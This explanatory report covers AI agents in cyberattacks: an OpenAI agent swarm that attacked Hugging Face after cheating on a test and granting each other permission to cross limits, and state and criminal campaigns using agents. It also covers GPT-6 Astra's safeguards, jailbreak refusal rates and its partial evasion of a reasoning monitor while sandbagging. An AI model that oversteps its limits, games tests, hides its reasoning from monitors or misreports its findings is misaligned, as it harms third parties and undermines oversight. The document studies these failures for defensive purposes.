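Developers have good reasons to reward persistence. Patel (2026) explains in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* that OpenAI wanted a model that would keep working on problems that feel impossible, such as mathematical conjectures that have stood for decades. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a paper partly inspired by the incident, reports that an experiment using similar agents on a useful problem succeeded where the researchers' earlier tools had not.

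The messages weakened some agents' restraint. One agent recognised that it should not cause unauthorised harm to real systems, and paused. Another agent then told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes, which the first agent treated as permission. Agents had no authority to give permission, but OpenAI found that the agents did not reliably distrust goals from other agents.

Other agents refused to take part, some of them after reading the messages and recognising that the group was attacking real systems. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) also describes agents that objected to particular tactics, and some that took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. Whether the same model kept to a limit could therefore vary between runs.

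The attack on Hugging Face did not improve the agents' scores. Most of the agents had already obtained the hidden codes they needed by cheating, in some cases days earlier. But they had read public descriptions of the test and concluded that it would also check whether they had used the intended vulnerability. OpenAI's version did not check this. Because of this mistake, the agents kept attacking Hugging Face, revising their tactics many times.

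The three causes OpenAI gives concern the models and the test, but people's decisions also mattered. Staff let the test continue after the alert of 27 June, and OpenAI restarted it after finding the compromise on 5 July. The company acknowledges it should have responded earlier to some of the signs. It also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but OpenAI already knew what to look for when it improved the monitors.

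Outsiders can check only part of this account. *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Hugging Face and the independent reviewers agree on the basic sequence of events but that the full transcripts are not public.

### When persistence goes past the task

In ordinary work, an agent that meets an obstacle should usually try something else. If a program will not install, for example, the agent can look for another version or write the missing part itself. This works well as long as a permitted option remains.

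An agent given an impossible task eventually runs out of permitted options. It will stop and report that it is stuck if it treats the limits as part of the task, but if it treats them as another obstacle, it will look for a way past them, such as stealing the answer from someone who has it.

An agent that makes more attempts is more likely to step outside its limits at least once, even if it does not become more reckless over time. Suppose it has a 1% chance of doing so each time it tries something new. On a task that it solves in ten tries, about 10% of runs will go out of bounds. If the task is impossible and the budget allows 200 tries, the figure is about 87%. OpenAI's finding that long runs more often went out of bounds therefore doesn't by itself show that the agents became more reckless as they worked.

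The agents' written reasoning is better evidence that some of them knew about the limits. One agent described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" and possibly risky, then returned to the goal of finding a solution. A clearer explanation of what it was allowed to do might have made little difference to that agent.

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 web security tasks to test how agents respond when only a forbidden action will reach the goal. In one, a client wants to know whether an ordinary helpdesk account can read a restricted support ticket, and tells the agent not to change who owns any ticket. The account can't read the ticket without breaking that rule, so the agent should stop there.

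Across eight models, agents broke the stated limits in an estimated 13% to 66% of runs. An automatic check confirmed violations in 4% to 32% of runs by looking for information that an agent could get only by breaking the rules. An AI judge identified the rest, but an audit found that it sometimes flagged runs that had stayed within the limits, so the estimates may be somewhat high. The tasks had no permitted solution, so these rates do not show how often agents break limits in normal work.

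A more capable agent can also be better at respecting limits. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 10 percentage points more tasks than Claude Sonnet 4.6 when there were no limits, and when there were limits, it respected them in 36 percentage points more of its runs.

OpenAI is now expanding its use of graders that assess how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did. These graders reward an agent for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. But users often want a clever shortcut, and OpenAI admits that the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable shortcuts is hard to draw during training.

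### Why a 100-fold reduction does not settle the matter

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure outside its ExploitGym task. OpenAI found that this tendency can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with the instructions and surrounding software from its products, instead of the lighter instructions OpenAI uses to test research models.

If that result holds, it is a large improvement from a change that does not require retraining. But OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and does not report the underlying rates or the number of runs. It also says only that the tendency "can" fall this much, not how often it does.

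A small remaining tendency can still matter when a company runs many agents. About 700 agents joined the attack. A hundredfold reduction would have left seven, and on 10 July a single agent found the login details and gave them to the rest. This is only an illustration, because OpenAI's test measures something different from joining the attack. But it shows why the rate for a single agent is a poor guide to the risk from a group that shares its findings.

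*OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) makes the related criticism that current alignment tests look for one kind of bad behaviour in one run. Some actions in the incident were not especially serious on their own. The harm came from their combination across many runs, which a test of separate agents could miss.

The production settings were also off when OpenAI needed them, because it was testing the model's maximum ability. Developers will keep running such tests, so they need safeguards that work without the model's usual restrictions.

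*Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that the isolation, the access to tools and the boundary of the task were all properties of the system around the model. A provider can train its model to behave more safely, but it does not choose the tools or credentials that each customer gives an agent. The 100-fold result therefore describes a model in OpenAI's setup, and another operator could get a different result.

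Extra instructions alone may not be enough in other setups. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 96 reported incidents with AI agents and ran current models on them. Repeating a rule after each tool result left most of the harm in place, but a warning that named the specific danger and its consequence reduced harm for all five models. Most of those incidents involved agents that overlooked an ordinary hazard while following instructions, so they are only loosely comparable to cases where agents knowingly crossed a limit. Someone must also foresee a danger to write a specific warning about it, and OpenAI had not foreseen this one.

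### Independent layers of defence

OpenAI says its main security lesson was not to assume that any single control will hold. It recommends overlapping controls to prevent, detect and limit attacks, each of which should work even if another fails. It also addresses this advice to other organisations, because it expects people to use groups of agents for deliberate attacks.

In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, the security engineer Marius Horatau (2026) argues that the incident was mainly a failure of ordinary security practice. Engineers have long assumed that hostile code will eventually escape from its sandbox, or isolated environment, so they design the surrounding systems to contain the damage. OpenAI did not follow this principle in the environment where it put a model trained to find and exploit vulnerabilities.

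The criticism is fair for OpenAI's side of the incident, and it makes the escape weaker evidence of what AI can do. It explains less about what happened at Hugging Face, where agents moved through another company's live systems in a few days without human direction. Better isolation at OpenAI would have prevented the attack without making Hugging Face's systems any harder to break into.

Layered defenses also have to account for repeated attempts. Suppose an attempt must get past three controls, each of which fails to stop it 10% of the time. If the controls are independent, one attempt in 1,000 gets through. If they all share the same weakness, as many as one in ten could. But even with independent controls, an agent that makes 1,000 unrelated attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

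Detection can greatly reduce that chance by limiting the number of attempts. If each failed attempt has a 1% chance of leading someone to stop the agent, its overall chance of success falls to about 9%, however long it keeps trying. But detection only helps if someone acts on the alert. On 27 June, OpenAI's monitoring worked and its responders correctly identified the source, but the agents kept running.

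OpenAI has since changed its rule for the most severe alerts. Responders now have 30 minutes to show that such an alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

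## Attacks by criminals and states using AI agents

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to, but other people have used agents to break into networks on purpose. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Perplexity have published the most informative cases. All four companies sell AI products, so they have an interest in how the public sees these attacks. Their accounts mix what they saw in logs and files with conclusions about who was responsible and how much the AI did, and the conclusions are usually less certain.

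### The campaign that Anthropic detected in 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

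The attackers chose the targets and misled Claude about the purpose of the work. Claude then mapped networks, found vulnerabilities, wrote exploits, tested stolen credentials and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. The attackers kept other decisions, such as when to start exploiting a target, whether to use stolen credentials for lateral movement and which data to take.

These decisions took little time. In Anthropic's example of breaking into a network, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. At that ratio, one person could in principle supervise 24 to 30 break-ins at once, though some would need a decision at the same time.

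Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It based the estimate on the speed, volume and pattern of requests, but does not say whether the percentage refers to actions, hours or something else. The figure presumably leaves out the work of building the custom software that coordinated the agents.

Claude's main failing was that it often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have credentials that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. The attackers therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Unlike in the Canadian study, a person could catch such mistakes before the next stage.

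The case is weaker evidence about recovery from failed attempts. Anthropic says that the attackers' software adapted later requests to what earlier ones had found, and that Claude could resume work over several days. But it gives no example of Claude replacing a failed plan with another.

In some of the intrusions, Claude extracted login details, system configurations and sensitive operational data. Anthropic banned the accounts and notified the affected organisations. It attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group but does not set out its evidence in the report. It also infers that attackers probably use other companies' models in similar ways, although it can see only how people use Claude.

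### What Google means by the first fully automated attack

In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first zero-day exploit that Google believed was developed with AI. By September, Google had seen agents troubleshoot failures under human direction, but no fully autonomous attack, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*. Two months later, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that the company had since seen one.

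*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes how the attackers built a system that used several language models to study security fixes for popular web software. The system worked out which vulnerability a fix had closed, wrote an exploit and launched it without asking anyone for approval. Google's analysts believe this was the first attack that AI ran from end to end.

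In Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026), Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, said the new element was using automation to find a vulnerability, write an exploit and use it to gain access. Those steps give an attacker only an initial foothold. Google also found scripts for exploring a compromised network and guessing passwords, but these do not show that the AI completed the rest of an attack chain by itself. Any claim that these hacks were the first must also be limited to deliberate attacks, because OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face without human direction.

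People still had to build the system and connect it to the models. Based on data from their server, the attackers appeared to be mainly interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Riley (2026) reports in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that the server also held data taken from victims, so the attackers had done some harm, but press accounts do not give the number of organisations they breached.

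Google infers from comments in the code that the attackers spoke Russian, but does not name a group or a state. Such comments are modest evidence, because people can copy code or plant misleading comments. Google also has a commercial interest in the finding, since its *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) presents a Google AI defence product alongside the threat.

The system is more like a single-pass pipeline than like the agents that solved Zero Energy. Otto describes it going from fix to exploit to attack, and doesn't mention it trying another approach after a failure. An attacker with thousands of possible targets may not need it to. If an exploit works against 1% of 5,000 websites, a single pass gives the attacker 50 footholds. Recovery matters much more to an attacker who wants to get into one particular network.

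### Thirteen minutes inside an internet provider

Microsoft's *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems* (Maniath and Jasmin, 2026), published on 1 December 2026, describes an AI-assisted intrusion at an unnamed internet service provider. The intruders got in through an application on one of the provider's servers. About seven minutes after the first command that Microsoft could recover, they were querying subscribers' names, addresses and telephone numbers. Within 13 minutes, they had installed remote access on three more servers, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026).

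Those times show how quickly the intruders could go from a foothold to data worth stealing. They exclude any earlier search for a way in, so the whole attack may have taken longer.

When database logins failed, the intruders tried other accounts and settings. When one of their tools misread its results, they repaired it. The compromised servers could not connect directly to the intruders' own system, so within minutes the intruders found another machine inside the provider's network that could relay the traffic. Finding that machine was replanning, rather than a retry like the tool repair, because the intruders stopped assuming that a direct connection would work.

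It is less clear whether the operator or the AI did the replanning. The compromised servers had communicated with an address that hosted the control panel of an AI platform for security testing. This links the attackers to the platform, but Microsoft acknowledges, in a statement quoted by The Hacker News, that it does not show how the operator and the AI divided the work. An experienced person can also change course after a failed login. The speed of the attack and the overlap between data collection and the spread to other servers suggest automation but don't prove it. According to ThreatRoundup's *AI-Assisted Intruders Hit an ISP’s Subscriber Data in Seven Minutes* (2026), Microsoft says that AI assisted parts of the work and does not call the intrusion fully autonomous.

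Microsoft suspects that attackers used similar tools in seven other intrusions. The victims included a government organisation, a national rail operator, a retailer and a university. Industrial Cyber Brief's *Microsoft links AI-driven attacks to ISP and rail provider intrusions* (2026) notes that Microsoft cannot definitively link the cases to one attacker.

### Two weeks of failure at Perplexity

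Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, reported a failed attack. The unidentified attacker wanted cloud credentials for using frontier models through someone else's account. According to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026), the attacker created the first accounts on Perplexity's service between 24 and 28 October 2026 and began testing its defences.

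The agent probed Perplexity lightly at first, then sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes on 2 November. Perplexity's monitoring flagged the activity that day. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* that the agent also searched the company's storage for private files 3,681 times over 14 hours without opening one. Its other attempts to obtain credentials, gain extra privileges and reach customers' data all failed. The probing stopped within a week of the first large burst.

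Perplexity could read the agents' working files because the attacker had left a server open to the public. A person set the goal, and the agents recorded what they learned and created further tasks for themselves. In one campaign, a single agent created 276 follow-up tasks in 19.5 hours and ran up to 14 of them at once. Perplexity also found 37 places where the agent had marked a line of attack as a dead end. Later tasks used 19 of these as starting points for something new.

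Those 19 are better evidence of adaptation than the number of attempts. The 3,681 file searches covered more than 3,300 different names, so about nine in ten tried a new name. But guessing another name still relies on the assumption that a private file is openly available somewhere, and Lohrasbi and colleagues would not count it as meaningful adaptation.

Changing course did not get the agent past the controls that held at Perplexity. At one of two other companies, it found a customer's login credential that somebody had deleted from the company's code but never revoked, and used it to take administrative control of that customer's workspace. According to The Hacker News, the attacks obtained cloud credentials at both of the other companies.

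Perplexity's records are direct evidence that the probing failed, but its conclusion that the agent worked almost entirely on its own relies on how the company interpreted the attacker's files. Perplexity also has an incentive to publicise the attack, because it credits its agent product with detecting it.

### Whether these agents trade stealth for speed

Google's analysts say that such tools give up stealth for speed. The evidence for speed is strong. Besides the internet provider case, ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes one in which attackers used agents to compromise a cloud system, then plan, build and run a mass theft of credentials, all in under six hours. Riley reports that a campaign against print-management software was under way four days after the vulnerabilities became public and reached hundreds of organisations. In one intrusion in that campaign,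 the attackers went from a foothold to top-level control of the network within minutes. The investigators believe, but have not proved, that language models wrote the exploits.

The agents were also noisy. In Anthropic's case, they sent several requests per second at peak times, and the company says the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Perplexity noticed its attacker during the first large burst.

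Trial and error lets an agent recover from failed attempts without already knowing a valid password or where to go, but each wrong guess can leave a trace. Systems usually record failed logins, refused requests and searches for files that do not exist. Ordinary users cause such errors too, but they seldom guess thousands of file names. An intruder who starts with a valid password and knows where to go may cause hardly any errors.

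An attacker can make the traces harder to connect by using many accounts and addresses. Perplexity's attacker used more than 40 accounts and about 290 internet addresses. If the agent had spread the 48,000 requests evenly over those addresses, each would have sent about one request every five seconds, which might look like a busy user. A defender would have to combine the records to see that the addresses were together sending more than 60 requests per second. A very large number of failures can also hide the attempt that worked, as happened at Hugging Face.

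How noticeable an attack is depends partly on the operator, who could keep the agent slow if willing to wait. At least five days passed between the creation of the first accounts at Perplexity and the alert, and the monitoring flagged the attack only after the agent sped up. Slowing down would not remove every trace, however, and GPT-6 Astra's middling score in Irregular's evasion tests suggests that capable models still leave detectable signs.

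The claim also lacks a comparison with human attackers, who have used noisy automatic scanners for decades. None of the four cases shows how many traces a person would have left in the same attempt. Google appears to regard the defenders' advantage as temporary, since Riley reports that the noise makes the tools easier to detect "for now".

### Why an early alert can still come too late

Suppose each failed attempt has a 1% chance of raising an alert, and defenders need 20 minutes to respond. A person who fails once every five minutes triggers an alert after 100 failures on average, which takes more than eight hours. They can then make about four more attempts before the defenders respond.

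An agent that fails once per second triggers the alert in less than two minutes on average, but it can make another 1,200 attempts in the 20 minutes before the defenders stop it. It therefore gets far more done than a slower attacker would, even though the defenders notice it much sooner.

| | Person | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Time between attempts | 5 minutes | 1 second |
| Average time until the alert | 8 hours 20 minutes | 1 minute 40 seconds |
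| Attempts during the 20-minute response | 4 | 1,200 |

At the internet provider, even an alert at the first recovered command would have left only seven minutes to protect the subscriber records, far less than the 30 minutes OpenAI now gives its staff to assess a severe alert. *Microsoft Says AI Hacking Tool Breached an ISP in 13 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the operation lasted only a few hours from first contact to containment. Containment was quick by human standards and may have prevented further damage, but it came too late to keep the intruders away from the records.

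Defenders can respond faster by letting software lock an account or disconnect a machine automatically. But software sometimes blocks legitimate users, and disconnecting the wrong server can shut down a service that customers depend on. Companies therefore have good reason to reserve automatic action for strong signs of an attack, such as thousands of searches for files that do not exist.

Perplexity was under much less time pressure because its controls automatically blocked every attempt, so its security team could investigate for days while the agent kept failing. Slow detection can therefore be useful as long as preventive controls keep blocking the attack.

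### The attackers who get caught

All of these attacks became public because somebody noticed them and chose to report them. Luck can play a large part in this, as it did in two further cases. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) describes an agent built to take up to 100,000 actions without human approval. The security company Symantec captured the agent's instructions because it contacted a decoy system. CyberInsider reports that researchers at the security team Cisco Talos learned about a Chinese-speaking criminal group's AI-assisted attacks after the group left a server directory open.

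| Case | What gave the attackers or their use of AI away |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sustained activity on accounts that the company could monitor |
| Google | A server that the attackers had left exposed |
| Microsoft | Connections from compromised machines to the attackers' control panel |
| Perplexity | A burst of requests, then an open server full of working files |
| Symantec | Contact with a decoy |
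| Cisco Talos | Connections from a compromised machine to an open server |

In three of the six cases, the attackers left their own files where outsiders could read them. More careful attackers would be less likely to appear in such a list.

This selection can make AI attacks look noisier than they are. Suppose agents carry out 50 noisy attacks and 50 quiet ones. If defenders discover 80% of the noisy attacks and 10% of the quiet ones, the public hears about 40 noisy attacks and five quiet ones. Nearly nine in ten known attacks are then noisy, compared with half of all attacks.

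Defenders may also discover an attack without realising that it involved AI. Even if the intruders had never connected the internet provider's servers to a recognisable control panel, the servers would have contained much the same traces of failed logins and changed routes. A model's developer can sometimes identify AI's role from its own records, as Anthropic did. But no developer sees the requests when attackers run an open-weight model on their own machines, and the attackers in Google's case used locally hosted models as well as commercial ones.

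The published cases cannot be used to calculate a success rate either, because many victims never disclose a breach and most companies have little reason to announce a failed attack. Symantec's case does not show whether the agent worked, because the decoy did not run the attackers' tools.

### What agents add for skilled and unskilled attackers

The clearest gain for a skilled group is time. The group in Anthropic's case already had people who could choose targets, judge the results and recognise when Claude had made up a credential. Claude let them work on many targets at once and kept records that made it easy for one operator to take over from another. The group mostly used ordinary security tools, so its advantage came from coordinating them rather than from new techniques.

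An attacker with little skill also needs the agent to supply expertise. Anthropic inferred that less experienced groups could now "potentially" carry out large attacks of this kind, but its own case involved a well-resourced group. Google went further in September 2026, warning that AI was giving attackers with fewer resources a reach like that of states (Townsend, 2026, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*). Symantec's researchers also concluded that their agent lowered the skill required, although none of its techniques was new.

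The best evidence for this view is that attackers no longer need to be able to write software to coordinate their agents. In 2025, the group that Anthropic caught wrote its own. A year later, Perplexity's attacker used a publicly available testing tool for the same purpose, and Google saw somebody use that tool in an intrusion at an American aerospace organisation.

Other evidence suggests that expertise still matters. After a software maker fixed two vulnerabilities on 21 October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that most did not work and were probably generated by AI. An expert can test such code and discard what fails, but a beginner may not know why it failed. Agents that test their own work narrow this gap, unless they mistake a failure for a success.

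Perplexity's attacker could run a persistent agent but left more than 10,000 files in public view. The agent may have supplied hacking skills to someone who knew little about hiding, or an expert may just as easily have made a careless mistake. None of the four companies measured how skilled the people behind the attacks were.

Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, expects states and criminals to benefit from AI agents in different ways. He told Information Age that states keep an advantage in long, sophisticated operations against chosen targets, while small criminal groups save the cost of hiring specialists. His view fits the cases fairly well, although there are too few to test it.

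The attackers who individually gain the most from an AI agent do not necessarily add the most harm overall. Suppose an agent lets an expert team breach 15 organisations a month instead of five, and lets a beginner breach one instead of none. The team gains ten times as much as the beginner, but if there are 100 beginners for every expert team, the beginners account for 100 additional breaches a month and the team for ten.

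Many attackers may not yet use agents in this way. In March 2026 Microsoft found that most malicious use of AI still consisted of producing text, code or media, while people kept control of objectives, targets and the decision to attack.

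## How OpenAI tested and restricted GPT-6 Astra

A developer's safeguards limit how attackers can use a commercial model, unless they find a way past them. In September 2026 OpenAI had to set those limits for GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for cyber capability. It released the model widely but reserved the most advanced security work for people and organisations it had vetted.

### Two ways to be "Critical"

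The rating comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a set of rules the company first published in December 2023 for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- without human help, it can find zero-days of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems and turn them into working exploits;
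- given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out new strategies for complete attacks on hardened targets.

A model could meet the first condition and fail the second if it can break into individual systems but can't work out where to find what it needs to reach its goal. The reverse is also possible, since an intruder with stolen passwords may reach the goal without using a zero-day.

The second condition covers whole attacks because the harm usually comes at the end of the chain. An agent given only a goal has to work out the steps itself and replace the ones that fail. Testing single exploits can't show whether it can do this.

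OpenAI's published reasons for the rating mostly concern the first condition. Its experts gave Astra a widely used browser and the core of an operating system to attack in a laboratory, and were not allowed to offer it any ideas. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on the model's tests and risks, Astra found several zero-days in the browser and had a working exploit after 29 hours. The experts then realised that this copy of the browser lacked some of the released version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the exploit to that version, which took another 12 hours. Astra gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

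The browser test included a recovery of sorts, but the experts, rather than Astra, noticed that the first success didn't count. Astra did change course by itself in a test of writing exploits for known vulnerabilities. When it failed to exploit the vulnerability it had been given, it used a different one from memory. OpenAI suspects that such recall inflated Astra's perfect score on this test, so it built a second test from 20 recent vulnerabilities. Astra still did much better on that test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days that it had discovered along the way.

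### From the August warning to the September release

OpenAI had paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion, including part of Astra's. The rest of the sequence took less than a month:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 6 August | Concluded from early tests that it could not rule out a Critical rating |
| 7 August | Published a warning and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules |
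| 28 August | Restarted a large training run that it had held back |
| 1 September | Announced that Astra met the Critical threshold |
| 3 September | Released Astra |

OpenAI acted on a suspicion in August. This was sensible, because people inside the company might have been using the model for weeks before proof arrived. The new rules covered isolated test environments, encryption of the model and monitoring of everything it did as an agent.

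A Critical rating does not forbid release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company delayed parts of the model's development and then judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. An internal advisory group made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership made the decision. OpenAI therefore wrote the threshold, measured the model against it, decided that the safeguards were good enough and sold the model. Outside testers supplied some of the evidence but had no vote in the decision.

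### What Irregular found

Irregular compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on three sets of tests. CyScenarioBench has ten scenarios, each a multi-stage attack in which the agent has to plan, adapt and recover from failures. FrontierCyber uses current software and hardware with no planted vulnerabilities. The third set has 22 short tasks that each test one skill.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
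| CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% | 59% |
| CyScenarioBench, solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| FrontierCyber, solved | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| FrontierCyber, hardest level | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Short tasks, network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks, finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks, evasion | 51% | 52% |

Astra solved nine of the CyScenarioBench scenarios at least once, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved six. Astra was also more reliable on the scenarios it could solve. If the scenarios are weighted equally, Astra succeeded in about 66% of its attempts at those nine, and Sol succeeded in about 45% of its attempts at its six.

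Better recovery and better exploits may each explain part of this, but the benchmark doesn't score recovery separately. Astra never failed a short network attack task but failed 41% of its attempts at whole scenarios. As with GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy, the longer attacks probably contained harder steps or required abilities that short tasks don't test.

FrontierCyber's difficulty levels are predictions, and they did not match the results well. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 14% on the Easy challenges, 15% on Medium and 17% on Hard. Astra scored 63%, 30% and 39%, so it too did better on Hard than on Medium. The top level, Elite, does seem to be harder. Astra failed all seven Elite challenges, which would happen only about 3% of the time if it were as likely to solve an Elite challenge as a Hard one.

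Unlike the other scores, the evasion score did not improve. This may be because a failed exploit gives an agent output it can learn from, while an agent that sets off an alarm usually isn't told and can't recover from a failure it doesn't know about. Irregular did not test this explanation. The 22 short tasks also cover three skills, so the evasion score is probably based on only a few tasks, and a modest improvement could have gone unnoticed.

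Irregular estimated that each solution cost about a third as much with GPT-6 Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming both models have the same price per token.

Irregular says it worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, and it thanked the company for its commitment to testing. A firm that needs early access to models has a reason to stay on good terms with their developers. It is unclear which way this would bias the results, because a high score suggests that the model is dangerous but also makes it more appealing to security teams.

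Unlike OpenAI, Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Astra exploited a browser in Irregular's tests too, but Irregular had switched off one of the browser's main protections, a kind that Astra got past in OpenAI's own test. The case for the first condition therefore depends heavily on experiments that OpenAI supervised itself. Outsiders can't easily repeat them because OpenAI is withholding the product names while the makers fix the vulnerabilities. For the second condition, the best public evidence at launch was a 59% success rate on simulated scenarios. Astra's later break-in to Zero Energy, a hardened network, strengthened that evidence in December.

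### Refusals and what they measure

OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in a test of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model give help it would normally refuse.

The comparison somewhat overstates Astra's advantage over OpenAI's earlier models, because OpenAI created the prompts with AI systems that it had told to defeat those models. OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker that it had not used in training, to check that Astra had not just learned to recognise one attacker's style. The test left out the filters around the model, so customers face obstacles that the figure does not reflect.

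At a refusal rate of 91.5%, 8.5% of the prompts still succeed. If someone tried 20 different prompts and each had an independent 8.5% chance of working, at least one would work 83% of the time. Real attempts are seldom independent, because a model that refuses one version of a trick will often refuse the next. But refusals alone are still a weak defence against a user who keeps trying. Four outside companies tried to break the full set of safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits. The company says it has taken measures against them, but it expects that some jailbreaks will always exist.

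### Accounts and monitoring

A second layer of restrictions applies to accounts. An account that repeatedly tries to chain exploits or search for vulnerabilities on a large scale can trigger a review. OpenAI may then apply stricter rules to that account, under which the model refuses most work that could serve either attack or defence. It can also restrict or ban the account.

Other software checks the conversation as it happens. A fast filter flags exchanges about dangerous subjects, and a slower model determines whether to block the answer. A separate monitor checks Astra's written reasoning and actions for signs that the agent is exceeding the user's instructions, and can pause or end the work. OpenAI concedes that the monitor may miss things and that some harm can happen before it intervenes, because it runs alongside the agent and does not approve each action in advance. For comparison,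 the attack in Microsoft's case took seven minutes to reach the internet provider's subscriber records.

Astra is also harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. In one experiment, OpenAI told both models to do badly on a test deliberately and hide it. A monitor that read only the written reasoning caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate errors but less than 11% of Astra's. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* (Patience, 2026) describes a real decline in how easily people can monitor the model's reasoning. Hacking is easier to detect because the actions themselves are incriminating. When OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy, a monitor with access to both its actions and its reasoning caught every successful attack.

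These layers matter less if the model stays within its limits without them, and OpenAI reports that Astra does so much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulated office work where the models met a warning or were denied access, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. In a test inspired by the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave both models very hard hacking tasks with a nearby decoy they were not supposed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoy in 55% of runs, and Astra in none.

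As in ScopeBench, the more capable model was also better at staying within limits. However, the decoy test covers only two planted targets, and OpenAI warns that a score of zero does not prove Astra would stay within every limit. Astra also showed signs of suspecting a test in about 9% of the coding tasks OpenAI used to simulate everyday work, compared with under 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

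OpenAI warned that these checks might flag legitimate activity as misuse, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The interruptions could also affect work with no obvious connection to security and agents that simply run for a long time.

### Harmless steps in a harmful order

A filter that judges one request at a time can detect only requests that are dangerous by themselves, and many of the steps in most attack chains are not. Suppose the thief who wants the contract asks one employee when reception closes, another which floor the manager works on and a third who looks after the spare keys. Each would probably answer, because visitors ask such things every day, and only someone who had heard all three questions would have reason to worry.

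A filter that judges each request separately misses how weak evidence adds up across requests. Suppose one user in 10,000 is preparing an attack, and an attacker is twice as likely as anyone else to send each request in a series. After one such request, the odds are about 5,000 to one that the user is harmless. After ten, they are about ten to one, and after 15, they are more than three to one that the user is an attacker. The odds would shift more slowly in practice because real requests overlap as evidence, but the filter would stay at about 5,000 to one however many requests the user sent.

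OpenAI acknowledges in its threat analysis that a user can combine permitted steps into a harmful whole, and it assesses the danger of an entire operation instead of single answers. Its monitors now take into account more of the activity of users it considers high-risk. Doing the same for everyone would mean reading and storing more of what ordinary customers write, and the company would still see only what happens on its own services.

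A developer can see more of an attack when the model carries it out, because the model's record contains the whole chain, including the failed attempts. If a person asks the model for advice and then carries out the attack themselves, the developer sees only the questions.

Even a complete record of the chain that proves somebody is breaking into a network may not show whether the owner agreed to it, because penetration testers work much as criminals do. The developer has to find that out in some other way, for example by checking who the customer is.

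### More help for vetted defenders

Daybreak is OpenAI's access programme for cyber defence. To get access, organisations can apply for their staff, and individuals can prove their identity. In August the company divided the programme into two tiers, Blue and Red, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* that the higher tier came with a more advanced cybersecurity model.

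OpenAI first gave Astra to a small group of testers and planned to open the Blue tier afterwards. Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write an exploit that proves a vulnerability is real with ordinary access, and 92% with Blue access. For simulated attacks that test an organisation's defences, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Vetted users still face limits, since Astra fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a separate test of a broader range of hacking work.

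These figures also show how useful a stolen account would be to an attacker. OpenAI lists the takeover of trusted accounts as a risk, and it requires individual members to turn on stronger account security before they can use the Blue tier. It also continues to monitor vetted users.

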